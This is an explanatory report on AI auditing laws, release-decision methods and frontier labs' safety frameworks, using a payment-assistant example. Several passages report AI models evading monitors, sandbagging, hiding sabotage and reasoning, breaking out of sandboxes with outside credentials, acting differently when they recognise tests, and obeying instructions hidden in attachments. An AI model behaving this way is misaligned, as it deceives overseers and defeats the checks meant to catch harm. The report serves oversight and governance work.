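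SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls them independent verification organisations. By 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them, for example over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. The organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. They must also report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

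No developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The main legal reason to do so is that someone harmed by an AI system may later sue. SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant in such a case, but not conclusive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early draft, courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if its system was certified when the harm occurred, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This much stronger protection would have persuaded many more companies to seek certification, but it would also have rewarded them for finding the most lenient certifier.

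Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. Its auditors must show competence, and a place on California's list of licensed auditors would be one way to do so, though California itself does not require audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

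### The European code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk agree to have qualified outside evaluators test those models, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Companies could use the second exception often while evaluators are scarce.

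The outside evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office along with the company's own assessment. Evaluators cannot block a release, but under the AI Act the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. None of the American measures described here gives any authority comparable power.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board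 should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems reported.

The accord covers training as well as finished products, and it mentions models that hack into systems in unintended ways, the kind of failure that occurred in July. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

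The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
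| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to point to evaluators they already work with. None of the published commitments covers what the auditors may see or whether their reports will be public.

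The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. An auditor that used the month to help write the standards would then be judging its own work. Desai, whose company sells AI audits, gives a similar example of an evaluator that helped design the controls under review.

The accord is voluntary, so it is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply with its law by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if that document requires independent audits at least as strict as its own.

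### Why a company can pass while its system fails

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed certain rules, while a safety audit checks whether a system is safe enough for its intended use. People easily confuse the two. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* wrongly reported that the new law makes companies prove their systems are safe before release. The governor's office itself called the audits "safety audits", according to MeriTalk.

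Suppose the company with the payment assistant has a written policy that staff must run the forged-invoice scenario 50 times before installing a new version. A manager may approve the version only if it never pays the criminal. The auditor finds the 50 transcripts, confirms that none contains a bad payment and checks the manager's signature. The company has complied with its policy, but an assistant that pays 2% of such forgeries would pass all 50 runs 36% of the time. The assistant might also obey every instruction hidden in an attachment, which the policy doesn't require staff to test.

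Conversely, if a deputy signed while the manager was on holiday, the company has broken its policy, even though the assistant may be safe.

The Illinois law gives developers much freedom in writing their rules. A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Act doesn't say how strict the thresholds must be. A company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A later auditor would compare the company's conduct with the rules in force at the time.

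The penalties may even discourage companies from writing good, specific rules. A company that promises to pause any suspicious test within 30 minutes risks a fine each time it takes 40, while one that promises to "respond appropriately" risks very little. Company lawyers will probably still prefer vague frameworks, even though competitors, customers and journalists can read and criticise them.

A company can also run every test in its framework, record the results honestly and still release a dangerous model if the tests give the wrong answer, for example because the model recognises them and behaves well. An auditor checking compliance has no duty to investigate whether the results are misleading, and the recommendations the Act asks for are only about improving compliance.

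An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have treated the two kinds of audit separately. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a state commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond those minimums. The final law dropped this division. It defines a "covered" audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, but verification organisations are chosen for their skill in assessing risk.

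### Standards, auditors and who picks them

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but there is no agreed set for auditing leading AI developers. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is the 2023 one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary.

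The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, Chamber representative Laura Bennett called the bill premature and warned that a registry without clear standards would promote audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The objection is sound, although the Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits. Customers may mistake registration for proof that an auditor is good. SB 813 should help if its criteria are demanding.

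Desai similarly criticises the White House accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, independent quality reviews, and reports that state their scope clearly. Without a clear scope, customers may take a favourable report on a few narrow questions as an endorsement of the whole system.

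Few people have all the skills these audits need. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence. AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, and the main professional body for American accountants now offer a joint service that examines a company's controls and runs technical tests on its agents every quarter. This service may be more useful to a buyer of something like the payment assistant than the Illinois audits, which cover only the developers of the largest models.

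MultiState sees the delay until 2028 as time to train more auditors. The six companies that signed the accord have much less time, since each is supposed to hire an auditor within four weeks of the White House announcement.

Under both the Illinois Act and the accord, the developer chooses its own auditor. The Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't define a financial interest. It also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron, or stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report. A judge might read the ban on financial interests as covering consulting, but it would be safer for the legislature to prohibit it explicitly.

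The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for these laws, argues that auditors stake their reputations on what they sign, and it cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen as proof that a scandal can destroy an audit firm. But Andersen collapsed only after Enron had failed, so the example doesn't show that the risk to an auditor's reputation prevents such failures. That risk is also a weaker deterrent when there are very few auditors, because a developer may have no one else to hire.

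### The case for starting with compliance

The best argument for compliance audits is that auditors already know how to do them. Nobody can yet certify that a general-purpose model is safe, and a law that required such a certificate would probably lead to either no audits or dishonest ones. But auditors can usually determine whether a company kept its promises. For example, an auditor can check compliance with OpenAI's 30-minute rule by comparing the time of each serious alert with the time staff paused the activity, and listing every case in which they took too long.

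Many failures are ordinary ones like this. An auditor who knew nothing about how models scheme might have found the weakness that let June's warning go unheeded if they had traced a few old alerts through OpenAI. The Illinois law would allow such a check, because it requires a company's framework to cover risks from internal use of its models and requires the auditor to assess internal controls.

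Until now, the public has had to trust developers to keep most of these promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois law with earlier ones in California, New York and the EU, which rely mainly on what developers disclose about themselves. Published audits should also make weak rules easier to see. For example, readers can ask why one company promises 50 tests and another promises 50,000, even if both comply fully.

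Financial audits have the same limit and are still useful. An auditor who approves a company's accounts doesn't promise that the company is a good investment, and most investors understand this. Coverage of the Illinois law shows that the public doesn't yet understand this about AI audits. California's SB 813 requires the state to announce prominently that publishing its criteria isn't an endorsement of any AI system. Illinois could require a similar notice on the first page of every audit report, stating whether the auditor tested the models.

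## Turning findings into a release decision

None of the American laws and agreements described above lets an auditor stop a release, so the developer decides. A company that buys an AI product must also make its own decision. The finance team now has test results, a list of findings and an audit report on the payment assistant, and someone must use them to decide what the assistant may do on Monday.

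### What to write down before the first test

The team should fix the claim, the threshold and the stopping conditions before anyone runs a test, just as it does the rules for judging each scenario. For the payment assistant, these might be:

- **Claim:** when handling invoices under $10,000 from registered suppliers, the assistant tries to pay an unapproved account in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.
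- **Threshold:** no such attempt in 2,995 independent runs, drawn at random from a realistic mix of invoices.
- **Stopping conditions:** testers stop after 2,995 runs. They stop at once if the assistant reaches a real bank account or anything else outside the test environment.

An assistant that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has just under a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. A rule that requires this result is good at rejecting bad assistants, but it also rejects many good ones.

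| True failure rate | Chance of 2,995 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 58,000 | 95% |

An assistant with half the permitted failure rate is rejected 78% of the time. The team can reject such assistants less often by running a longer test and allowing a few failures. Under each rule below, an assistant that fails once in 1,000 runs still has only a 5% chance of being accepted.

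| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |

Simulated invoices cost little, so the longest test is probably the best choice, but the team has to choose the test's length before it starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 4,742 runs and allow one failure in total. An assistant that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance again.

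A permitted failure still goes on the list of findings, because its transcript may expose a fault much more serious than its frequency suggests.

### Grading the findings

Safety engineers usually grade a hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Khlaaf recommends building AI risk assessments on MIL-STD-882E, an American military standard that works this way. In one example, Khlaaf rates harmfully biased text from a language model as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which covers rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

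For an AI agent, it helps to split likelihood into how often the situation arises (exposure) and how often the agent then fails (reproducibility). The team should also record which safeguards stand in the way. Here are three invented findings:

| Finding | Severity | Exposure | Reproducibility | Safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to pay a forged invoice | Up to $10,000, rarely recovered | About 10 forgeries a year | 3 of 50 runs | The payment service blocks unapproved accounts | Fix, and test the block directly |
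| Pays twice after a timeout | One supplier overpaid, usually recovered | About 200 timeouts a year | 50 of 50 runs | None | No release until fixed |
| Sends the supplier list to a stranger who asks in an attachment | Private data lost for good | Up to the attacker | 1 of 50 runs | None | No release until fixed |

The forged invoice is the most newsworthy finding, but it leads to less than one attempted payment a year, and the payment service should block that payment. The timeout would cause about 200 double payments. The third finding has the lowest failure rate, but attackers can send as many attachments as they like.

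If the assistant fails 1 run in 50, the failure may have a specific cause rather than occurring at random 2% of the time. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, with causes that only a change in design or documentation can remove. Language models add some randomness, but the team should still look for what was different about the failed run. If that run's attachment was in Polish and the other 49 were in English, the assistant may fail on every Polish attachment.

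Khlaaf also distinguishes between a system being safe and a system doing what its designers intended. An assistant told to pay every approved invoice on the day it arrives could follow that instruction and still empty the account before payday. No tester would mark those runs as failures, so someone outside the project should read a few of the successful transcripts and ask who might be harmed.

### Fixing and retesting

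After a fix, developers rerun the scenarios that failed. This shows whether the fix had any effect, but the assistant may have learned to handle only those scenarios. If the developers trained it to reject forged invoices that mention a closed bank, it might still pay one that mentions a merger.

The team should keep some scenarios that the developers never see, preferably written by other people. The supply is limited because a scenario is no longer a fresh test once the developers have read a failed transcript from it and designed a fix around it.

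OpenAI tried to test GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on material the model had not seen in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 component that became public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in tests of resistance to harmful requests came from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data.

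New scenarios from another organisation can produce very different results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on outside software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

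The two tests present different temptations, so their results don't contradict each other. But anyone who read only the first result would have been too optimistic. By then, OpenAI had revised its system card to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Without one, a decision-maker has to guess how the test results fit together.

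In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone can't support such a case for anything beyond everyday risks. The most critical conventional systems aim for less than one failure in a billion uses, and showing this by testing would take about three billion runs without a failure. Engineers therefore supplement testing by understanding the system almost completely. They know what could go wrong, which part of the design prevents it, and why that part works in situations nobody has tested.

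Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is infeasible for machine learning, because developers create the behaviour by training on examples and can't follow the inner workings in detail. They therefore want engineers to trust the AI as little as possible and to surround it with guards, which are simpler parts that check what it does, such as the blocking rule in the payment service.

If a guard fails independently of the assistant it checks, testing the two separately takes far fewer runs than testing them together. Suppose the assistant tries to pay an unapproved account once in 1,000 invoices, and the guard misses one attempt in 10,000. A bad payment would then get through once in 10 million invoices. Testing the whole system to that standard would take about 30 million clean runs, while testing the two parts separately would take about 33,000 in total, at slightly lower confidence.

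The claim of independence is the weak point, because the assistant and the guard both rely on the supplier register. If a criminal changes an account there, both will treat it as approved. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many disasters come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly, often because engineers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly.

Even a much better model lets through some attacks that the guard needs to stop. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a criminal's emails were as effective as those attacks, sending about 330 would give the criminal an even chance of at least one success.

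The safety case for the assistant could have four parts:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant seldom tries to pay an unapproved account. | 2,995 clean runs on fresh scenarios | Real email differs from the test email. |
| The payment service blocks any attempt. | The auditor's reading of the code and direct attempts | Staff use the emergency override. |
| Approved accounts belong to real suppliers. | Two people check each new account, and they caught the forgeries that testers planted. | Someone edits the register directly. |
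| Staff notice a bad payment in time to recover it. | Daily comparison with the bank's statements | The payment goes out before a long weekend. |

People who want to release a product are good at filling in the second column, but the company should assign the third to someone who has no stake in the launch and enough time to look for flaws in the argument.

Guards work best where engineers can define the bad outcome exactly. A payment to an unapproved account is easy for software to recognise, but a conversation that slowly encourages someone to harm themselves is not. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need AI themselves. For general-purpose models, they put more weight on recovering from failures, but recovery is little help if the harm is irreversible.

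### Four possible decisions

The team has more choices than yes and no.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What it could mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The safety case holds and the remaining findings are minor. | The assistant pays invoices under $10,000. |
| Staged release | The tests went well, and a few more failures would be tolerable. | It pays invoices under $500 for one office. |
| Restricted access | The danger depends on who uses the system or what it can reach. | It drafts payments and an employee sends them. |
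| Delay | A severe finding is open, or important evidence is missing. | The clerk keeps paying the invoices. |

Staged release tests the assistant on real invoices, which produces evidence no simulation can match, but the team sees only the failures its monitoring detects. Suppose the assistant handles 30,000 invoices, one per session, and the monitoring finds no bad payment. The upper bound on the rate of *detected* failures is then about 1 in 10,000. If the monitoring catches half of all failures, the bound on the true rate is twice that, about 1 in 5,000.

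The assumption that monitoring catches half of bad payments needs evidence too. If the team planted 100 bad payments and the monitoring caught 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 41%, which raises the bound to about 1 in 4,100. Planted payments may also be easier to spot than real ones. If the monitoring checks only for new bank accounts, it will miss every duplicate payment, however many sessions it covers.

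At 50,000 invoices a year, the company needs about seven months to reach 30,000. A vendor with a hundred customers of that size could reach 30,000 in just over two days if its customers share their results. The vendor can therefore move through the stages much faster than any one customer, and buyers should ask for the vendor's combined results.

A stage with no detected failures still provides little evidence about rare attacks. In the earlier example, one invoice in 5,000 was forged and the assistant paid 30% of the forgeries. If monitoring catches half of the bad payments, that assistant has about a 41% chance of finishing all 30,000 sessions without a detected failure. The team therefore still needs to run the forged-invoice tests, even if the pilot goes well.

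Each stage needs a limit on losses and a rule for returning to an earlier stage. For example, one payment to a criminal could send the assistant back to drafting only, with no meeting needed. Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor the company's training and testing at roughly 20% of what the training and testing use.

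### Who decides, and what the record should contain

One named person should make the decision, because members of a committee can each later say that they relied on the others. The decision-maker's bonus should not depend on the launch date, and they should be able to block the release without asking anyone.

The company should also record who disagreed and why. This protects the people who objected and gives the decision-maker a reason to answer them. It also helps after an incident, when people tend to remember having had doubts. The whole record can fit on a page:

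| Item | Record for the payment assistant |
|---|---|
| Decision | Staged release: one office, invoices under $500, for 30,000 sessions |
| Decided by | The finance director, on the advice of the security team and the internal auditor |
| Risk accepted | Up to 1 bad payment in 1,000 attempts reaching the payment service's block |
| Dissent | A security engineer wanted the emergency override removed first. The director kept it for payroll failures and limited it to two people. |
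| Go back to drafting if | Any money reaches an unapproved account, or monitoring is down for more than an hour |
| Decision void if | The vendor changes the model, anyone adds a tool or raises the limit, the company starts taking invoices from a new country, or forgeries become three times as common |

The last two conditions are easy to forget because they involve no change to the software, but the safety case depends on the invoices as well as the assistant.

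### Fixed thresholds or judgement

The leading AI developers face the same choices with far less certainty about what could go wrong. Some of their rules set a threshold in advance, and others leave the decision to judgement at the time.

The argument for a fixed threshold is that people set it before they know whom it will inconvenience. Case-by-case judgement is much easier to bend, because people can always find a reason to treat the current release as an exception. With a fixed threshold, outsiders can check whether the company kept to it, and an employee who wants to delay a release can point to the rule instead of arguing with the chief executive.

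A threshold set before a risk is understood may measure the wrong thing. In 2023, for example, nobody could have written a sensible rule about agents leaving each other notes on a package server. A bad rule also takes staff time that could have gone into real safety work.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels, specified the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes this change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on leading models.

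The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't. The company still commits to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy calls for a strong argument that each risk is contained, instead of the old safety levels. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

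*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the policy's rewrite, defends the change in part by arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety efforts. It also concedes that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

The collective action problem is real, but any developer can use it to justify going ahead, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with its competitors', both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when it thinks the absolute risk is high.

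In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the trust. They also pass on the internal feedback, so a written objection should reach the board. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

Outside review plays a smaller part in the decision. The policy requires it only when a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and also leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it. The reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so the company will often have made its decision before they respond. Anthropic would like to move the review earlier but has not promised to.

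OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", that trigger safeguard requirements, but it leaves people to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. A High model can't be released until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical one also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

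There was also some doubt in August about who did the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times described the team that assesses catastrophic risks as disbanded in July, while OpenAI insisted that it still existed. Outsiders can't easily judge a framework that relies on expert judgement if they don't know who the experts are.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also combines the two approaches. It defines critical capability levels, and the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one.

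For the payment assistant, a fixed threshold is clearly better, since everyone agrees on what a bad payment is and testers can count the bad ones. Where nobody knows what to measure, a company can still set rules in advance for who decides, what they must read, and who has to agree before they override an earlier promise. It could also let people delay a release on their own judgement, but require a second signature when they use judgement to go ahead.

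### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra is the best public example of a company acting on a Critical rating. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

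A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's main public evidence was that Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any in the hardest category.

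OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter reading of "many" systems, despite the considerable disadvantage to itself. A company eager to avoid the rating could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many".

The decision to release depended on the safeguards. In tests of requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Even at the higher rate, if ten such requests were independent, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one would get past the model. OpenAI therefore added filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The decision combined a delay, a general release and restricted access.

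Monitoring is the main concern. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. As evidence that Astra misbehaves less in the first place, OpenAI cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but a model that was better at hiding misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

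Three months after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power.

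Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% under the same test conditions. These test conditions favoured the model. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result still fits the second condition for a Critical rating well.

It does not show whether OpenAI was right to release the model, because the institute had switched off the safeguards that decision depended on.

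### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied more on judgement. In November 2026, the company rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

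The fall from 39% is impressive. But Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic's policy does not set a failure rate at which a "low" risk becomes a moderate one, so a reader can check the company's reasoning but can't say that it broke a rule. The rating would be easier to trust if Anthropic stated in advance which results would change it, such as a 10% failure rate in the sandbox test or one serious incident among its own staff.

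Release may also be the wrong moment for the main decision. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of one model when it goes public. For its first such assessment, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. OpenAI now requires alignment tests before its own staff can use a model like Astra, so one decision comes earlier.

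### Findings without a public response

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined how companies responded to outside testers' reports on leading models. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as evidence of a possible safety hazard in a particular model or company, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

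For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

The public record is consistent with companies having acted on anything from 14% to 100% of the findings. A company might fix a problem quietly, deal with it in the next model without naming the tester, or avoid describing a repair because the details would help attackers. It might also have good reasons to think a finding was wrong, so companies did not necessarily ignore the other 86% of the warnings.

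The study also can't count problems that testers reported privately and companies fixed before release, since those may never appear in a published report. Outside testing could therefore be more useful than the 14% suggests.

When a published problem gets no public response, customers and other developers usually can't find out whether it still exists. If a tester reports that a model obeys instructions hidden in attachments, a finance team using the model needs to know whether the current version still does. Without that information, the team has to run the test itself or assume the problem remains.

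The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal arrangements for responding to findings and checking the fixes, modelled on those in industries such as medicine, transport and finance.

A simple version would require very little of a developer. For each serious finding, it could publish within 30 days whether it has fixed the problem, has accepted the risk or disputes the result, and then invite the original tester to retest with new scenarios. If it needs to keep the details of a repair secret, it can still publish the date and the result of the retest.
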